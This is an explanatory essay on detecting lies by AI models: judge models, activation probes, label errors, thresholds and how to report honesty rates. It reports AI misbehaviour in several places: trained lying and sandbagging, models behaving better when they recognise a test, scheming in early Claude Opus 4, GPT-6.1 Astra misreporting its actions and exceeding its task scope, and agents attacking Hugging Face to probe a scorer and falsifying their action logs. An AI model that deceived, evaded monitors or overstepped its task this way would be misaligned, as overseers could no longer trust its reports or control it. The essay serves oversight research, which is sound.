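When an AI model denies having a goal that it hides from its users, its developer would like to know whether it is lying. Several detectors work well on models instructed to lie, but most have done much worse on models that learned to lie during training, the case that worries developers more. Researchers also struggle to establish which of a model's statements are lies, so the published error rates may be too high or too low.

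### How the detectors work

These studies test language models, which write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many write out their reasoning before they answer.

The simplest detector is a second language model that reads the transcript. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, used GPT-5.5 Pro as the judge. It read the conversation and the tested model's reasoning, but not the system prompt, the standing instructions that might have told the model to lie. It rated its confidence that the model had lied from 0 to 10, and the researchers counted 8 or more as a "lie" verdict. This method works on any model whose text the researchers can see, but the judge has little evidence if the model gives no reasoning and nothing in the conversation contradicts its answer.

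A probe reads the model's internal activity. As the model processes a token, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A researcher builds a typical probe as follows:

1. She has the model process statements under instructions to be honest and under instructions to deceive.
2. She records the activations h at one layer.
3. She finds weights w and a constant b that make the score w · h + b high for the deceptive cases and low for the honest ones.
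4. To test a new reply, she averages the score over its tokens.
5. She calls the reply a lie if the average exceeds a threshold, which she usually sets so that only 1% of replies to ordinary, harmless requests exceed it.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues published a well-known probe of this kind in 2025. Using a probe requires access to the model's activations, which companies usually don't give to outsiders.

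An examiner can also ask the model further questions, such as "Did you lie?", but a model that has just lied may lie again. In 2023 Pacchiardi and colleagues asked yes-or-no questions unrelated to the suspected lie. After each question, they measured how much more probable "yes" was than "no" as the model's answer, and they trained a classifier to recognise the pattern that follows a lie. Cooney and colleagues tested this method with 50 questions. They also tested a new detector, Did-You-Lie. For this, they asked the model whether it had lied in its last message and used a probe to read the activations at the word "yes" or "no", which can flag a lie even when the model denies it.

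### What a model believes

Most of these researchers count a model's statement as a lie if the model believes it is false. An experimenter who tells a volunteer to lie about last weekend can be confident that the volunteer knows the truth, but it is less clear what a language model believes, or whether its beliefs stay the same from one conversation to the next.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), of Google DeepMind, argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers do not yet have the confidently labelled examples they need to evaluate these detectors. They treat a system as believing something to the extent that assuming so helps to predict its behaviour. For example, a dog's owner knows that it wants food and can infer what it believes about the food from where it looks. Researchers are much less sure what a language model wants, if anything, so they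 can infer less about its beliefs from its behaviour.

They are mainly interested in strategic deception, where a system tries to make someone believe something false to achieve a result. Some false statements involve no such attempt, just as a stick insect fools predators without planning to. A model trained to give wrong answers to users named Alice may simply have learned a response, without trying to make Alice believe anything. If a detector does not flag those answers, it may have missed a lie, or it may be right that the model was not lying.

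Many experiments get models to lie by giving them a role. In one prompt from MASK, a widely used honesty benchmark, the model is a secret service agent who has to report to the president after a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was secure, but added stage directions about its posture and steady voice. MASK would label this reply dishonest, though Gemini seems to have been writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who had probably written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher.

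A prompt can also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a model from another company, and found it very difficult to get Gemini to drop this identity. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have the same effect. If the first prompt changed Gemini's beliefs about itself, Gemini was not lying when it said "I am Qwen", even though the statement was false.

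Sometimes a model's own response gives reason to doubt the label. In an early version of one test, Gemma 3 27B was told that a correct answer to a multiple-choice question would help the user build a biological weapon, and was asked to reply with a single letter. It often chose a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so deliberately to disrupt the user's plan. Since it explained this immediately, it is very unlikely that it was trying to deceive the user.

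Researchers can avoid the question of intent by looking only for statements that the model believes are false, but they still have to deal with fiction and changing beliefs. They can also use the model's written reasoning to label lies. Smith and colleagues think this is sound for current models, but it would mean labelling a lie as honest whenever the reasoning does not mention it, so a detector that recognised only lies planned in the reasoning would get a perfect score.

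Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, are more optimistic. They accept any of three kinds of evidence that a model believes something:

- the conversation contains clear evidence for it, such as the result of a search the model has just run;
- the model says it when researchers remove the pressure to say the opposite;
- the model could not have done well in training without learning it.

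The first kind gives the most reliable labels, because any competent reader can check them against the transcript. But a careful reader could also catch those lies without a detector. Researchers need one of the other two to label a denial of a hidden goal, and Smith's examples show how the second can fail.

### Labels that change on review

Liars' Bench (Kretschmar et al., 2025) is a collection of lies and honest replies from several models. The reason for lying varies by setting. In one, a reply counts as a lie if the researchers told the model to deceive and it wrongly answered a question it otherwise answers correctly, according to *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026). In another, the researchers trained models to assume, for example, that the user is male and to deny knowing the user's gender. In a third, a model claims not to know how to do something dangerous,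 although it gave the correct answer in a different context.

Detectors that worked in one setting often failed in others, and many had a balanced accuracy close to chance. Some did worse than chance. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes mostly on simple fabrications and tested them on four settings from *Liars' Bench*. A standard probe on the model Mistral Small had an AUROC of 0.84 when the model had to convince the user of something false about itself, such as that it was human. When the model denied dangerous knowledge, the AUROC was 0.13, so the probe usually gave honest replies higher scores than lies. *Liars' Bench* had reported 0.12 for another model.

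Someone who knew about this reversal could flip the verdicts and get an AUROC of 0.87. A new probe trained on half of the data from the same setting and tested on the other half reached 0.95. The activations therefore contain information that separates the two groups, although some of it may concern the topic of the question rather than lying. A developer who meets a new kind of lie has no labelled examples, so they cannot know whether to trust a probe's verdicts or flip them.

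Wrong labels may explain some of the failures. One setting uses multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology and cybersecurity, and treats a wrong answer under pressure as a lie. If the answer key is wrong, a correct answer can be labelled a lie. Cooney and colleagues had another model check the key, and it disagreed with the key for 34% of the replies labelled as lies and 13% of those labelled honest. In the worst case, where all the disputed "lies" are honest, even a perfect detector would seem to catch only 66% of lies. The checking model can also make mistakes, and Cooney and colleagues do not know how much label errors affect published results.

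Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, put more work into their labels. The team, which included two researchers from Anthropic, asked models questions neutrally and recorded the answers, then asked again with prompts that put the models under pressure. One prompt told a model playing chess that its operators would delete it if its rating rose above 1200. If the new answer contradicted the first, the team marked it as a possible lie. GPT-5 then reviewed the cases with full information about how the researchers had produced them. The team collected about 200,000 examples from eight families of models in 12 settings.

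The review changed about 25% of the labels overall, and 46% in a setting that tested whether models judge a message differently when they think they wrote it. Many of the original labels in that setting may have reflected random variation in the models' answers. If a model is unsure of an answer, adding a hint to the question or asking it twice can change what it says without any intention to mislead.

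The new labels are uncertain too. The team chose GPT-5 because it agreed most often with a human annotator, but they used only one annotator, who checked at most ten examples in each category. On factual lies, GPT-5 agreed with her on eight of ten examples, which is consistent with a true agreement rate between about 44% and 97%.

### Lies of a new type

Hopkins and colleagues then trained models from the Gemma 3 family to say whether they had lied in a given transcript. They used half of the lie types for training and kept the other half for testing. The AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the types used in training, but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on the new ones, which was barely better than asking a model without this training.

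When false alarms have to be rare, the difference between detectors is larger than their AUROCs suggest. If the scores for lies and for honest statements follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUROC of 0.95 catches about 50% of lies at a 1% false positive rate, while one with an AUROC of 0.70 to 0.75 catches 6 to 8%.

The detectors seem to have learned what the lies in each setting looked like. Training on cases where a model denied being able to draw with text characters helped a detector recognise models that deliberately played bad chess, since in both cases the model pretends to be unable to do something. Training on factual lies did not help with roleplay. In research on human lying, a classifier fitted to one small sample fails on another for a similar reason, but here a larger and more varied training set did not solve the problem.

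Large models did well without any special training. Qwen3-235B reached an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 when researchers asked it about the transcripts. Models of all sizes did better when asked whether "the AI in this conversation" had lied than when asked "Did you lie?" But some transcripts contained explicit instructions to lie, which made those lies trivial to spot. GPT-5 had also decided the labels by reading the same transcripts, so Qwen may have scored well partly because large language models interpret transcripts in similar ways.

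Other studies have found the same weakness in probes. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) reports that a detector separated instructed lies from truthful replies almost perfectly, but barely picked out lies the model told without instruction. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) compared 2,000 probes and found that the design of the system prompts explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, more than the choice of layer or training data. Probes matched to a known type of deception did better than a single general probe, but a developer can only use a matched probe if she already knows what kind of lie to expect.

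### The UK AI Security Institute's study

Cooney and colleagues tested whether detectors work better on more capable models, and whether they still work when a model has learned to lie in training. To test the first, they gave trivia questions to 31 models, the largest about 500 times the size of the smallest. If a model knew the answer to a question, they asked the question again under one of 64 system prompts that encouraged lying or one of 64 that encouraged honesty. All four detectors (the judge, the Goldowsky-Dill probe, Did-You-Lie and the unrelated questions) tended to do better on more capable models, with rank correlations between capability and balanced accuracy of 0.41 to 0.71.

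For the second question they needed model organisms, which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a known fault. They examined seven existing families and found little evidence that most of these models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about. Many were versions of Llama 3.3 70B, which is also bad at describing itself. Before this training, when asked about faults it did not have, it confessed to them in up to 20% of its answers, compared with at most 2.5% for two newer Qwen models.

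The team therefore made its own 13 organisms, with seven kinds of hidden behaviour. Some assume the user is a woman, or a man, and deny knowing the user's gender. Others deliberately get maths questions wrong, but only in English. To make an organism, the researchers described the behaviour in a system prompt and collected the model's replies and reasoning. Another model lightly edited the replies, and the researchers then trained the original model on them without the system prompt.

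They checked the hidden beliefs in two ways. They discarded any reply in which the model's reasoning did not clearly show the belief, and they gave some of the organisms tasks unlike those in training. For example, an organism that assumes the user is a woman should use feminine forms when it translates the user's sentence "I was very pleased" into French. The gender organisms built on the newer Qwen model showed the intended assumption in 78% of such cases, and those built on the older one in 60%. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new questions. These rates need not reach 100%, because a model can often answer sensibly without using the hidden belief.

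The table gives the median results for the three detectors that do not read the model's reasoning.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

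The judge did much better on the trained lies, with a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but Cooney and colleagues attribute part of this to how they selected the replies. They kept only those whose reasoning revealed the hidden belief, and the judge could read that reasoning. Polygraph studies have the same problem when they count only cases confirmed by a confession. The judge also depends heavily on having reasoning to read. On the instructed lies, it scored 0.98 for GLM-5.1, a reasoning model, and 0.53 for Llama 3.3 70B, which is not a reasoning model.

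To find out why the other detectors did worse, the researchers gave an ordinary Qwen model the system prompts behind the gender organisms, so that it told the same kind of lie without being trained to. The Goldowsky-Dill probe and the unrelated questions still scored close to chance, so they fail on this kind of lie even without the training. Did-You-Lie scored 0.85, which suggests that the training caused its decline.

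### Thresholds that do not carry over

The Goldowsky-Dill probe's balanced accuracy fell to 0.52 on the organisms, where chance is 0.5. The share of lies it flagged was only 4 percentage points higher than the share of honest replies it flagged. Its AUROC fell only to 0.75, so lies still usually scored higher than honest replies.

Both figures can be correct because balanced accuracy depends on the threshold and the AUROC does not. Suppose the threshold is 10. On instructed lies, honest replies score around 5 and lies around 15, so the threshold separates them well. On an organism, honest replies score around 3 and lies around 5. The lies still tend to score higher, but hardly any exceed 10, so balanced accuracy is low. It would also be low if all the scores moved up and the probe flagged nearly everything, so balanced accuracy alone cannot show which way the scores moved.

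If the scores for lies and truths follow bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.75 allows a balanced accuracy of up to 0.68. So about half of the fall from 0.85 to 0.52 came from a badly placed threshold, and the rest came from the detector separating lies from truths less well.

A developer could try to set a new threshold for each model. To control false positives, she would need only a sample of honest replies, which she could get by asking about things the model has no reason to hide. The gender organisms, for example, should honestly deny knowing the user's hair colour. The new threshold would make the false positive rate predictable, but it wouldn't make the probe much more useful for this purpose, because at a 1% false positive rate a probe with an AUROC of 0.75 would still catch only about 8% of lies.

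Even a detector with a very high AUROC can miss most cases when its threshold is set to allow few false positives. A probe in *AgentDecept* (2026), a benchmark for models that use software tools, had an AUROC of 0.979 for falsified information. It caught 56.8% of cases when the threshold was set for a 2% false positive rate, but only 18.9% when it was set for 1%. In *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), the selected detector caught 38% of lies at a 1% false positive rate and 73% at 10%, with thresholds set separately within each setting.

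A detector can also raise more false alarms with real users than on the test set used to choose its threshold. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) studied detectors for prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards, not lie detectors. One detector, set to flag 5% of a curated set of harmless prompts, flagged between 12 and 27% of the harmless prompts that real users had written.

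A mistake in setting the threshold can change a study's main result. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that their probe caught at least 96% of lies at a 1% false positive rate. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this figure only by copying an apparent error in the published code. The original paper describes averaging the token scores in each reply, then setting the threshold at the value that 99% of honest replies fall below. The code instead pooled the tokens from all the replies and used the value that 99% of individual tokens fell below. A reply of 500 tokens then counts fifty times as much as a reply of 10, so several short honest replies could exceed the threshold without raising it much.

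After this correction, the probe caught 73.2% of the lies in a roleplaying test instead of 96%. The original threshold must therefore have been so low that the probe flagged more than 1% of the honest replies used to set it.

### Detecting the model instead of the lie

Researchers sometimes collect lies from one model and honest statements from another. A classifier can then score well by telling the two models apart, perhaps by vocabulary or sentence length.

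Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues found this error in a test for sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), reported in *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*. Their probes read a numerical summary of the text, not the tested model's activations. The probes caught 89% of sandbagging cases when the test set included several models. When the deceptive and honest texts came from the same model, they caught only 2% (95% confidence interval 0 to 8%). The probes could also tell one model's honest texts from another's.

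Any researcher can easily run that last comparison as a check. Lin and colleagues also recommend checking whether a detector merely reacts to wrong answers, since a language model they used as a monitor tended to flag incorrect answers as suspicious. A different method, which compares a model's behaviour across contexts, still caught 67% of sandbagging cases at a 5% false positive rate after accounting for these confounds. So sandbagging leaves detectable signs, but the original 89% figure was not evidence of them.

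### The weak hope and the strong hope

Cooney and colleagues distinguish two uses for a lie detector. In the first, which they call the weak hope, the detector is one of several tools that help auditors find bad behaviour. It can be wrong fairly often, and may even respond to something that merely tends to accompany lying, because auditors can treat a flag as a reason to look for other evidence. Even the Did-You-Lie probe, with its modest results on trained lies, could help auditors decide where to look.

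Under the strong hope, a detector justifies confident claims about what a model believes, such as a probability of at least 95% that it does not believe it has a particular dangerous goal. A developer could then rely on the model's denial of that goal. One reason to aim for this, according to Cooney and colleagues, is that a model would probably have to be aware of a dangerous goal in many situations to pursue it consistently without being caught. But they point out that a model could have a bad goal without being aware enough of it to report it. A perfect lie detector would pass that model, because its denial would be sincere.

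The corrected figures for the Goldowsky-Dill probe show how far the strong hope is from being met. Suppose that the probe catches 73% of lies and flags 1% of honest denials. A "lie" verdict would then be strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of 73. When the probe finds nothing, the ratio is

(1 − 0.73) / (1 − 0.01) = 0.27

After a clean result, a developer who thought there was a 50% chance that the model was lying should lower that estimate to 21%, and one who started at 10% should lower it to 3%. She would meet the 95% standard only if she started below about 16%. At the original rate of 96%, the same result would have lowered a 50% estimate to 4%. The correction therefore matters most to a developer who hopes to clear a model.

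She could ask the question again in different words. But as with repeated polygraph tests, this adds less if the errors have the same cause, for example if training has changed a model's activations in a way that hides all of its lies. Suppose the probe catches 95% of the lies told by three quarters of lying models and only 8% of those told by the rest, for an average of 73%. The table shows how far clean results would lower a 50% suspicion in this case.

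| Clean results in a row | Chance of a lie, independent errors | Chance of a lie, shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21% | 21% |
| 2 | 7% | 18% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 15% |

In the last column, most of the lying models that keep passing are ones that the probe can hardly read.

These calculations use a rate measured on a model playing a role. On the model organisms, the probe's balanced accuracy was only 0.52. If it still flagged 1% of honest replies, it caught only about 5% of lies. A reply judged 50% likely to be a lie would then still be 49% likely to be one if the probe didn't flag it.

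Newer probes have done much better. Hollinsworth and colleagues at FAR.AI trained theirs on 163,016 transcripts covering many kinds of falsehood. Their most complex probe is a small neural network that combines activations from several layers and many tokens. They tested it in the setting from Cooney's study, with two organisms that both deny having the same hidden goal. Only one has that goal, so the same denial is a lie only when that organism gives it. The probe achieved an AUROC of 0.995 and caught 94% of the lies while flagging 3% of the honest denials.

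At those rates, a clean result would lower a 50% suspicion to 6% and a 10% suspicion to 0.7%. That is close to what the strong hope requires, and it shows that probes can detect trained lies. Although the comparison is between two different models, the researchers trained the probe on a separate collection of transcripts, so it had no labelled examples from which to learn to tell those models apart.

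The result still comes from model organisms that researchers made, and their lies may be easier to detect than those of a model that developed a hidden goal by itself. Researchers must find out what an organism believes before they can show that it is lying, which is already a form of lie detection. The test therefore leaves out lies that no current method can reveal. Cooney's organisms also learned from replies generated with a system prompt, so their lies may still resemble instructed ones inside the model.

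Cooney and colleagues also did not train any of their model organisms to evade a detector. *Avoiding AI Deception* (2025) found that training with a detector can make a model honest or teach it lies that the same detector misses, so a report must state whether developers used the detector in training. Cooney and colleagues propose contests in which one team trains models to lie undetected and another tries to catch them without too many false alarms. The share of lies that the second team missed would be a more cautious figure to use in the calculation for a clean result, provided that the first team's training pushed models to evade the detector as strongly as real training might.

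## How should honesty results be reported when the decision is whether to release an AI model?

A developer might announce that its model has a 92% honesty rate, or that its lie detector catches 73% of lies. The detector's figure doesn't show how often the model lies, so someone deciding whether to release the model mainly needs the honesty rate, which means here that the model lied in 8% of the tests. But few people have time to read thousands of transcripts, so developers usually have another language model judge them, and the judge's mistakes distort the honesty rate.

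### How often models lie under pressure

The honesty benchmark MASK measures how often a model lies when a prompt gives it a reason to. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues introduced it in *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) because many supposed honesty tests measured accuracy, which is whether a model's beliefs are correct. A model that believes Sydney is the capital of Australia and says so is inaccurate but honest. Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but no more honest.

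The test has three steps:

1. The researchers give the model a prompt that puts it under pressure to lie, like the one in which a secret service agent reports to the president.
2. They ask about the same fact without the pressure, to find out what the model believes.
3. A judge compares the answers. If the first contradicts the second, the model lied.

According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), MASK has over 1,500 examples in six categories. In some categories, the model can repeat a falsehood it told earlier, invent statistics or continue a draft that contains false claims. In one category, the prompt supplies the facts, so the researchers skip the second step.

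Anthropic's scores from spring 2026 are fairly high. Three of them come from *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of the system card (the report a developer publishes with a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview. The figure for Opus 4.7 comes from Mashable's *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026).

| Model | MASK honesty rate |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 95.4% |
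| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.1% |

Few users push a model to lie as hard as MASK's prompts do, so a score of 95.4% does not mean that users hear a lie in one conversation out of 22. Lying could even be more common in ordinary use than the score suggests, because a model might have reasons to lie that MASK leaves out. Readers also need to know how a score treats evasive answers. If it is the share of answers that are not lies, a model can raise it by refusing to answer.

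Small differences between scores may be due to chance. If Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 each answered 1,500 examples once, their 1.2-point gap has a 95% interval from about −1 to 3.4 points. In a 2024 paper on error bars for model evaluations, Evan Miller of Anthropic recommends comparing two models question by question, which usually narrows this interval because the same questions tend to be hard for both models.

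### Correcting the lie rate for the judge's mistakes

A judge flags some lies and also some honest replies. If p is the true lie rate, TPR the judge's true positive rate and FPR its false positive rate, then

flag rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

and therefore

p = (flag rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Suppose a judge with a 1% false positive rate flags 2% of a model's replies. If the judge catches 73% of lies, as the corrected probe did in Cooney and colleagues' roleplaying test, the true lie rate is 0.01 / 0.72, or 1.4%. If it catches only 10%, the true lie rate is 0.01 / 0.09, or 11%. The lower catch rate is realistic for lies that a model learned in training, since a probe with an AUROC of 0.75 would catch about 8% of them at the same false positive rate. If a developer reports only that the judge flagged 2% of replies, readers can't tell whether the model lies in 1.4% of its replies or 11%.

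The number of replies matters too. The table assumes that the judge flagged 20 of 1,000 replies and that the developer knows both error rates exactly.

| Share of lies the judge catches | Corrected lie rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 73% | 1.4% | 0.4 to 2.9% |
| 30% | 3.4% | 1.0 to 7.1% |
| 10% | 11% | 3 to 23% |

In practice, the developer also has to estimate the error rates. If the judge flags 5 of 500 honest replies, its false positive rate could be from about 0.4% to 2.3%. At 2%, false positives alone would account for all 20 flags, and the corrected lie rate would be zero.

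She can collect more honest replies fairly easily, but the catch rate is harder to measure because she needs known lies that resemble the ones her model would tell. If she measures it on lies she instructed the model to tell, she will probably overestimate the catch rate and so underestimate the lie rate. The safest course is to publish the corrected lie rate for several plausible catch rates, as in the table.

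Comparisons between models can go wrong even when the developer uses the same judge for both, because the judge's false positive rate may differ between them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz discusses this possibility in *GPT 5.5*, a review of OpenAI's system card for that model. Suppose the judge catches 73% of each model's lies, and flags 2% of the old model's replies and 1.5% of the new one's. The new model looks more honest. But if the judge wrongly flags 1% of the old model's honest replies and only 0.3% of the new model's, perhaps because the new one writes more plainly, the corrected lying rates are 1.4% for the old model and 1.7% for the new one.

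### What a clean test proves

Suppose a developer runs 300 tests and finds no lies. If the model lies in a share p of conversations, the chance of a clean result is (1 − p)^300. At p = 1%, that is 0.99^300, or about 5%. A higher lie rate would make a clean result even less likely, so the upper 95% bound on the lie rate is about 1%. For n clean tests, the bound is approximately 3 / n.

A bound of 1% still allows up to 10,000 lies in a million conversations. To lower the bound to one lie in a million, the developer would need about three million tests with no detected lies. The calculation assumes that the judge misses nothing. The bound rises to 1.4% if the judge catches 73% of lies, and to about 10% if it catches 10%.

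The tests must also be independent. A developer who runs 30 scenarios ten times each has 300 results, but if the model always behaves the same way in a given scenario, she has only 30 independent tests and the bound is 9.5%. For Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic ran 2,300 sessions based on about 1,150 scenarios, according to *Section 4a*, another summary of that system card. If none of the sessions had contained a lie, the bound would have been between 0.13% and 0.26%, depending on how much the model's behaviour varies between runs of the same scenario.

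The last condition, that the tests represent real use, is hard to meet. Developers usually write scenarios to provoke bad behaviour, so 300 clean results from them may be more reassuring than 300 clean results from ordinary conversations. But they give no information about situations that nobody thought to include.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it recognises the test, which researchers call evaluation awareness. In a study published in September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, trained two OpenAI models to reason about principles against covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information that matters to a task. Covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% of tests for o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

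However, the trained models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers edited the reasoning to state that the situation was a test, and more common when they edited it to state the opposite. So part of the improvement may have come from models behaving well because they thought they were being tested.

Anthropic has found similar signs in its own models. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the company's finding that suppressing the model's awareness of tests modestly increased some kinds of misbehaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 reports hints that the model recognised tests and reasoned about how graders would score its answers. Anthropic also found that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being in a test significantly more often than earlier models did, and that its internal activity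 largely distinguished tests from real use. The effects on behaviour seem modest so far.

Evaluation awareness can make a clean result much weaker. Suppose a model told no lies in 300 tests but recognised 240 of them as tests. Only the other 60 show how it behaves when it believes the situation is real, and 60 clean tests give an upper bound of 4.9% on its lie rate, or up to 49,000 lies in a million conversations. If it recognised all 300, the developer has no bound for real use. A developer should therefore report how often the model seemed to recognise a test and give the lie rate separately for the tests it didn't recognise. This would only partly solve the problem, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

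Developers can avoid some of this problem by measuring behaviour in real use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports unwanted actions in under 0.01% of the completions monitored during internal use. The figure covers more than lies and, like a test result, depends on the monitor's catch rate. If the monitor caught a tenth of the unwanted actions, the true rate could be as high as 0.1%, or 1,000 in a million completions. Employees may also ask for different things than the public does.

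### Three decisions

In May 2025 Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to deploy it, internally or publicly, because it schemed and deceived so often. Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card. Anthropic attributed most of the findings to the early version being too willing to follow harmful instructions, a fault it had since largely fixed. It also objected that Apollo's scenarios were extreme and did not closely resemble real use. It saw such behaviour much less often when it ran some of Apollo's published prompts on later versions, and it released the final model.

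Anthropic deserves credit for publishing advice against its own model. But the card gave Apollo's conclusions without the rates behind them, and Apollo had tested a different version from the one Anthropic released. Readers could test the released model themselves, but they had to rely on Anthropic's account of how much it had improved. To fix this, Apollo could have repeated its tests on the final version, and Anthropic could have published both sets of rates.

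Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September 2026. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the model got the best scores of any model so far on the company's automated behavioral audit, its most comprehensive alignment test. The company had also added longer tasks, impossible tasks and scenarios modelled on real incidents to its testing, though it acknowledged that the testing still had limits. According to Franzen's *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (2026), the audit had roughly 2,000 scenarios, and the model did better than recent Claude models on nearly every measure.

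That comparison shows progress, but it doesn't give a lie rate. Even if 2,000 independent scenarios had produced no lies, the upper bound on the lie rate would be 0.15%, or 1,500 lies in a million conversations. Outside evaluators tested Opus 5.5 before release, including METR, a nonprofit that studies the abilities and behaviour of AI models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that external testing agreed with its conclusion about how far the model can automate AI research. That finding concerns ability, and a model can be equally capable whether or not it is honest. METR's report in the card for the later Claude Mythos 5.2, which Mowshowitz reviewed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), also concerned capabilities.

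A better audit score does not necessarily mean less risk. In August 2026, the month before it released Opus 5.5, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, recent disclosures about incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made the company less certain. It kept the estimate at "low" for Opus 5.5 despite that model's record score. Anthropic had earlier called Mythos Preview its best-aligned model by a significant margin but probably also its riskiest, because a more capable model can do more harm on the rare occasions when it misbehaves. Wider use can also outweigh a lower lie rate. A model that tells half as many lies per conversation as its predecessor but handles three times as many conversations tells 50% more lies in total.

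OpenAI has published far less about GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026 but shelved in late September after internal tests. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor, did not accurately disclose what it had done in some tests, and tended to exceed the scope of its tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The press reports do not include rates for these behaviours or the threshold for release.

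Outsiders can check almost nothing in this account because OpenAI has not released the model. The decision to withhold it is some evidence that it was dishonest, since a company has little reason to exaggerate the dishonesty of its own product. But without figures, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the model lied in 1% of tests or 20%, or compare it with the next version.

OpenAI intends to keep the same base model, investigate the cause of the problems and use reinforcement learning to reward the correct behaviour, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. If OpenAI trains the model on the tests it later uses to decide on release, a better score may show only that the model has learned those tests. It would need to keep some tests out of training and report those results separately.

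### How METR inferred the agents' motives

After an incident, investigators have to explain what a model did and why. In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face while taking a test of hacking skills. OpenAI allowed two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate on its premises for six days. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that the agents seemed mainly to want to find out how the test's automated scorer worked, not to steal the answers.

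The investigators had more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators relied heavily on another AI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to read them. To assess motive, it examined 100 agents that had joined the attack during the busiest hour. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer, but 89 were also interested in finding solutions or records of earlier attempts. When it had to choose a main motive for each agent, it chose the scorer for about 60 and solutions or records for about 30.

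METR warns that it had no time to check these classifications carefully and that the two motives were often hard to tell apart. The correction for an imperfect judge shows that labelling errors could change the counts substantially. Leaving aside the ten or so agents with other motives, if Sol correctly labelled 95% of the agents that mainly wanted the scorer but also gave that label to 40% of those that mainly wanted solutions, its labels would give 60 agents wanting the scorer and 30 wanting solutions when the true numbers were 44 and 46. The investigators could have estimated these error rates by reading a random sample of the transcripts, though the transcripts were so long that even a small sample would have taken a long time.

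There were other reasons to be careful with Sol's judgements. About 5% of the agents in the attack were instances of Sol. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. In one case an agent gave a malicious change an innocent description, and Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators noticed no lies in Sol's analysis but were not confident they would have caught any.

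What the agents already knew and believed is better evidence of their motive. They had worked out the answers the test expected, but they wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. (OpenAI had not set up that check.) Stolen answers would therefore have been of little use to them, but information about the scorer could have helped. Attacking Hugging Face makes more sense as an attempt to learn about the scorer than as an attempt to steal the answers, and this argument doesn't depend on Sol's labels.

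The agents' reasoning is also more believable than a suspect's statement to the police, because the agents apparently did not expect the scorer to read it. They tried to falsify the record of their actions but showed no interest in falsifying their reasoning. Agents successfully disguised actions in about 7% of the transcripts. The disguised actions that investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but the investigators could not rule out better-hidden ones.

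Another of METR's estimates shows how much a rate can depend on definitions. Using a strict classifier, METR estimated that at least 20% of agents were clearly interested in tampering with their transcripts. Earlier estimates were around 50%, but they used looser criteria that also counted some other ways of tampering with the scorer. A report that gave only one of these figures would make the rate seem more precise than it is.

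OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions and a limited period, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published version. OpenAI allowed only thirty direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, while METR's private report had over a hundred. METR took no payment, though it accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth roughly $400,000. METR states that OpenAI removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where noted in the report. These disclosures help readers weigh the conclusions, but readers still cannot see the transcripts.

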